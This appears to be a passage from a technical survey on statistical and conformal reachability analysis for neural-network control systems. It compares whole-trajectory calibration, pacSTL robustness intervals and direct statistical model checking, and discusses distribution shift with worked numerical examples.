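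Probabilistic verdicts are easy to mistake for proofs. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, note that NNV's conformal mode gives only probabilistic guarantees. But the competition scores all "property holds" verdicts in one category, so a probabilistic verdict earns the same ten points as a proof unless another tool finds a counterexample. The same group's new Python tool, n2v, also has a conformal mode.

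### From one step to a whole trajectory

Tumlin and colleagues write that any analysis containing a CP-Star step has that step's coverage and confidence. In a control loop, however, the network runs at every time step, and its inputs at time step 20 no longer follow the distribution that generated the starting states.

An engineer could calibrate a separate set for each of 50 steps, using simulated states from that step. If each set has a coverage of 0.999, up to 0.1% of trajectories may leave the set at each step, possibly different ones each time. The union bound therefore guarantees a joint coverage of only 1 − 50 × 0.001 = 0.95. The confidence also falls to 0.95, because any of the 50 calibrations could fail. Restoring both to 0.999 would require a coverage and confidence of 0.99998 for each set, and about 675,000 calibration trajectories instead of 9,230.

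A better method gives each trajectory a single score, its largest scaled error over all steps and state variables. If this score is below the threshold, every error along the trajectory is within its limit. One calibration therefore covers the whole run, and the number of samples does not depend on the horizon. Huang and colleagues need only 59 trajectories for a coverage and confidence of 0.95. They scale the error at each step by its standard deviation because otherwise the large errors late in a run would also inflate the early sets.

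For a temporal formula, the sets at different steps should also share their predicate variables. In the brake example, a car that starts too fast has a predicted excess of 0.5α at step 1 and 0.25α at step 2. Let 0.03 now be the error limit for whole trajectories, so that the sets are

e₁ = 0.5α + 0.03β₁ and e₂ = 0.25α + 0.03β₂.

Suppose the requirement is e₁ ≤ 0.3 → e₂ ≤ 0.2. The set at step 2 reaches 0.28, so testing that set alone can't show whether the requirement holds. But e₁ ≤ 0.3 implies α ≤ 0.66, and then e₂ is at most 0.195. Slow cars also meet the requirement, because their excess never rises above 0.03. The formula therefore holds for all trajectories in the enlarged set, and so for at least 99.9% of real trajectories if the calibration used 9,230 trajectories as above.

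This can be combined with a ProbStar calculation on the surrogate. Suppose a set of starting states has probability 0.97, and the formula holds on that set for every permitted error β. The real probability of satisfaction is then at least 0.97 − 0.001 = 0.969, with the confidence of the calibration. This requires the calibration to have used the same distribution of starting states as the ProbStar calculation.

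*Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* (Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh, 2024) builds whole-trajectory sets of this kind. Its main example is a simulated quadcopter with 12 state variables and a neural network controller, subject to random noise for 100 steps. A ReLU surrogate takes the starting state and returns all 1,200 later state values at once, so its errors do not build up from step to step. NNV computed the surrogate's reachable set as 64 stars.

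The method used 20,000 calibration trajectories for a coverage of 99.99%. An earlier method that calibrated every value separately and applied the union bound would have needed at least 24 million. Training took about two hours and the reachability analysis 160 seconds. All 10,000 new test trajectories stayed inside the set.

However, the 99.99% is a marginal guarantee. Even if the threshold was the largest of the 20,000 scores, the probability that the calibration set gives coverage below 99.99% is 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 14%. At a confidence of 0.999, the same data support a coverage of at most 99.965%.

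A single surrogate for thousands of steps would be too large to train and analyse. In *PCA-DDReach*, Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2025) therefore divide the run into segments and give each its own small network, which predicts the segment directly from the starting state. They also shrink the box of errors by rotating it so that its sides follow the directions in which the errors vary most. They used this method to compute sets for a car powertrain with 27 state variables over 4,000 steps.

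To join the segments into one large star, PCA-DDReach gives each segment its own predicate variables. This breaks the link between steps in different segments, and some proofs of temporal formulas, such as the one in the sign-flip example, need that link. All the small networks start from the same initial state, so an engineer could restore the link by keeping the initial state's variables in every segment. With exact analysis, this means combining the ReLU cuts of all segments, which may produce many more stars.

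Other papers calibrate different quantities. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) considers both separate bounds for each step and a more efficient bound for the whole time series. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025) covers systems where the plant's equations are known but a neural network interprets the sensor data. It uses conformal prediction to bound only the perception errors and ordinary reachability analysis for the rest.

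### pacSTL: robustness intervals from sampled sets

*pacSTL* (Krasowski, Dietrich and colleagues, 2025) connects sampled sets to signal temporal logic. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", the usual name for a guarantee with a coverage and a confidence. The method takes one set per time step, computes the smallest and largest value of every predicate over it, and passes these intervals through the formula's minima and maxima. If a trajectory stays in all the sets, its robustness must lie in the resulting interval, so the coverage of the whole sequence of sets carries over to the formula.

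One test of the method used a simulated quadrotor with random disturbances. For five seconds, the quadrotor must stay below 1.5 metres and must not move fast and rotate fast at the same time. It must also rise above 0.85 metres within the first second and stay above that height. The test used 1,500 simulated flights to build an ellipsoid for each step and another 1,500 to measure coverage. With confidence 1 − 10⁻⁹, at least 90.9% of flights have a robustness between 0.035 and 0.1305. Positive robustness means that a flight meets all the requirements, so at least 90.9% of flights meet them, with the same confidence.

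Measuring coverage on whole flights was essential here. The guaranteed miss rate of a single ellipsoid was between 5.3% and 8.5%, which adds up to more than 100% over 20 steps, so the union bound would have guaranteed nothing. The miss rate for whole flights was only 9.1%, because flights that leave one ellipsoid tend to leave others too.

The real coverage of the robustness interval is probably much higher than 90.9%, because that figure counts a flight that leaves an ellipsoid as a miss even if it satisfies the formula by a wide margin. Krasowski and colleagues simulated another 150,000 flights, and the robustness of every one was inside the interval.

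However, pacSTL does not link the states at different steps, so it would return "undefined" for the sign-flip example. Star sets with shared variables keep this link, but they need a surrogate that predicts whole trajectories, while the ellipsoids need no surrogate.

### Sampling the formula directly

Statistical model checking is simpler than any of these methods. It simulates random trajectories, evaluates the formula on each one, and counts the violations. If n independent runs produce no violation, the probability of a violation is below ε with confidence 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. Showing that this probability is below 0.1% with confidence 0.999 takes 6,905 runs without a violation. If there are violations, the binomial sum from the calibration gives the bound. With three violations in 10,000 runs, the violation probability is at most 0.131% with confidence 0.999.

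Simulation needs no surrogate or reachable set, and the formula can be as complicated as the user likes because evaluating it on one trajectory takes almost no time. Simulation also follows each trajectory from start to finish, so it preserves the link between time steps.

Direct sampling is hard to improve on when there is only one requirement to check. In the TinyYOLO test, NNV could have checked each property on the 9,230 calibration outputs. If none violated it, the violation probability would be below 0.075% with a confidence of 0.999. This guarantee is slightly stronger than the star set's and requires no training or linear programming.

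Krasowski and colleagues made a similar comparison for the quadrotor. From the same number of flights, direct sampling gave a robustness interval from 0.063 to 0.1195 with a guaranteed coverage of 97.8%. The interval is narrower than pacSTL's and has higher guaranteed coverage. Direct sampling took 6.6 seconds and pacSTL took 0.4, but 6.1 seconds of the direct sampling time went into simulating flights, so the two methods would take about the same time with stored flights.

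Unlike direct sampling, a set gives a guarantee that covers many formulas at once. If a trajectory stays in the set, every conclusion drawn from the set is true of that trajectory, including conclusions about formulas written after seeing the set. With direct sampling, each additional formula adds another chance of being misled by an unlucky sample. If the engineer fixes the list of formulas beforehand, accounting for this takes only modestly more runs. For 100 formulas, each with a coverage of 0.999, a joint confidence of 0.999 takes 11,508 runs without violations, compared with 6,905 for one formula. But an engineer who looks at the trajectories and then adjusts the formula until none violates it needs new samples.

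Sets are also convenient when the formula changes during operation. In another test, Krasowski and colleagues monitored a ship that meets another ship head-on. The formula depends on the positions and headings of both ships, which keep changing. The researchers computed sets of the other ship's possible movements in advance, then shifted and rotated them to match the current situation. Each evaluation took 82 milliseconds on average.

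### When deployment differs from calibration

All sampling guarantees apply to the distribution that produced the samples. Engineers often measure a change in distribution by the total variation distance τ, the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new distributions assign to the same event. A set with 0.999 coverage in the simulator has at least 0.999 − τ coverage in the real system, which is at least 0.949 if τ is 0.05. The same subtraction applies to pacSTL and statistical model checking.

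The program can allow for a known limit on τ by choosing a higher threshold. For the powertrain, Hashemi and colleagues wanted 95% coverage despite a τ of up to 4%, so they calibrated for slightly more than 99%. This works only if τ is smaller than the permitted miss rate. With a τ of 0.1% or more, no threshold can guarantee 99.9% coverage.

In the 2024 paper, Hashemi and colleagues computed sets for an unstable oscillator and then increased the noise, which changed the distribution of errors by a τ of about 0.21. For a target coverage of 77%, the corrected set contained 95.9% of the new trajectories and the uncorrected set contained 56.5%. They estimated τ by comparing 300,000 trajectories from each version of the system. Engineers don't have that many trajectories from a real aircraft before its first flight, so in practice they often have to assume a value for τ.

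A new controller, including a retrained one, also changes the distribution, so samples from the old loop guarantee nothing about the new one unless τ is known to be small. Huang and colleagues reduce this problem for plants that are linear apart from random noise. They fit a linear plant model and calibrate only its prediction errors, given the commands the controller actually sent. The reachable sets account for every command within fixed limits, including those from a new controller.

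If the fitted model were perfect, the errors would come only from the noise, and the coverage would not change. With a slightly wrong model, the errors depend somewhat on the states that the new controller visits. In experiments that changed both the controller and the starting states, the average coverage stayed above 99%, while the coverage of sets calibrated directly on the states fell. However, the resulting set is larger because it includes commands that no sensible controller would send.

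Exact star sets remain valid under any distribution, as long as the starting states and disturbances stay within the analysed limits and the plant behaves like its model. A ProbStar's sets hold under the same conditions, but its probability also depends on the assumed distribution. If the mean or covariance changes, the program can keep the stored stars and repeat only the integration. If the change also moves more starting states outside the limits, the truncated mass increases, and the program needs a larger starting set and a new reachability analysis.
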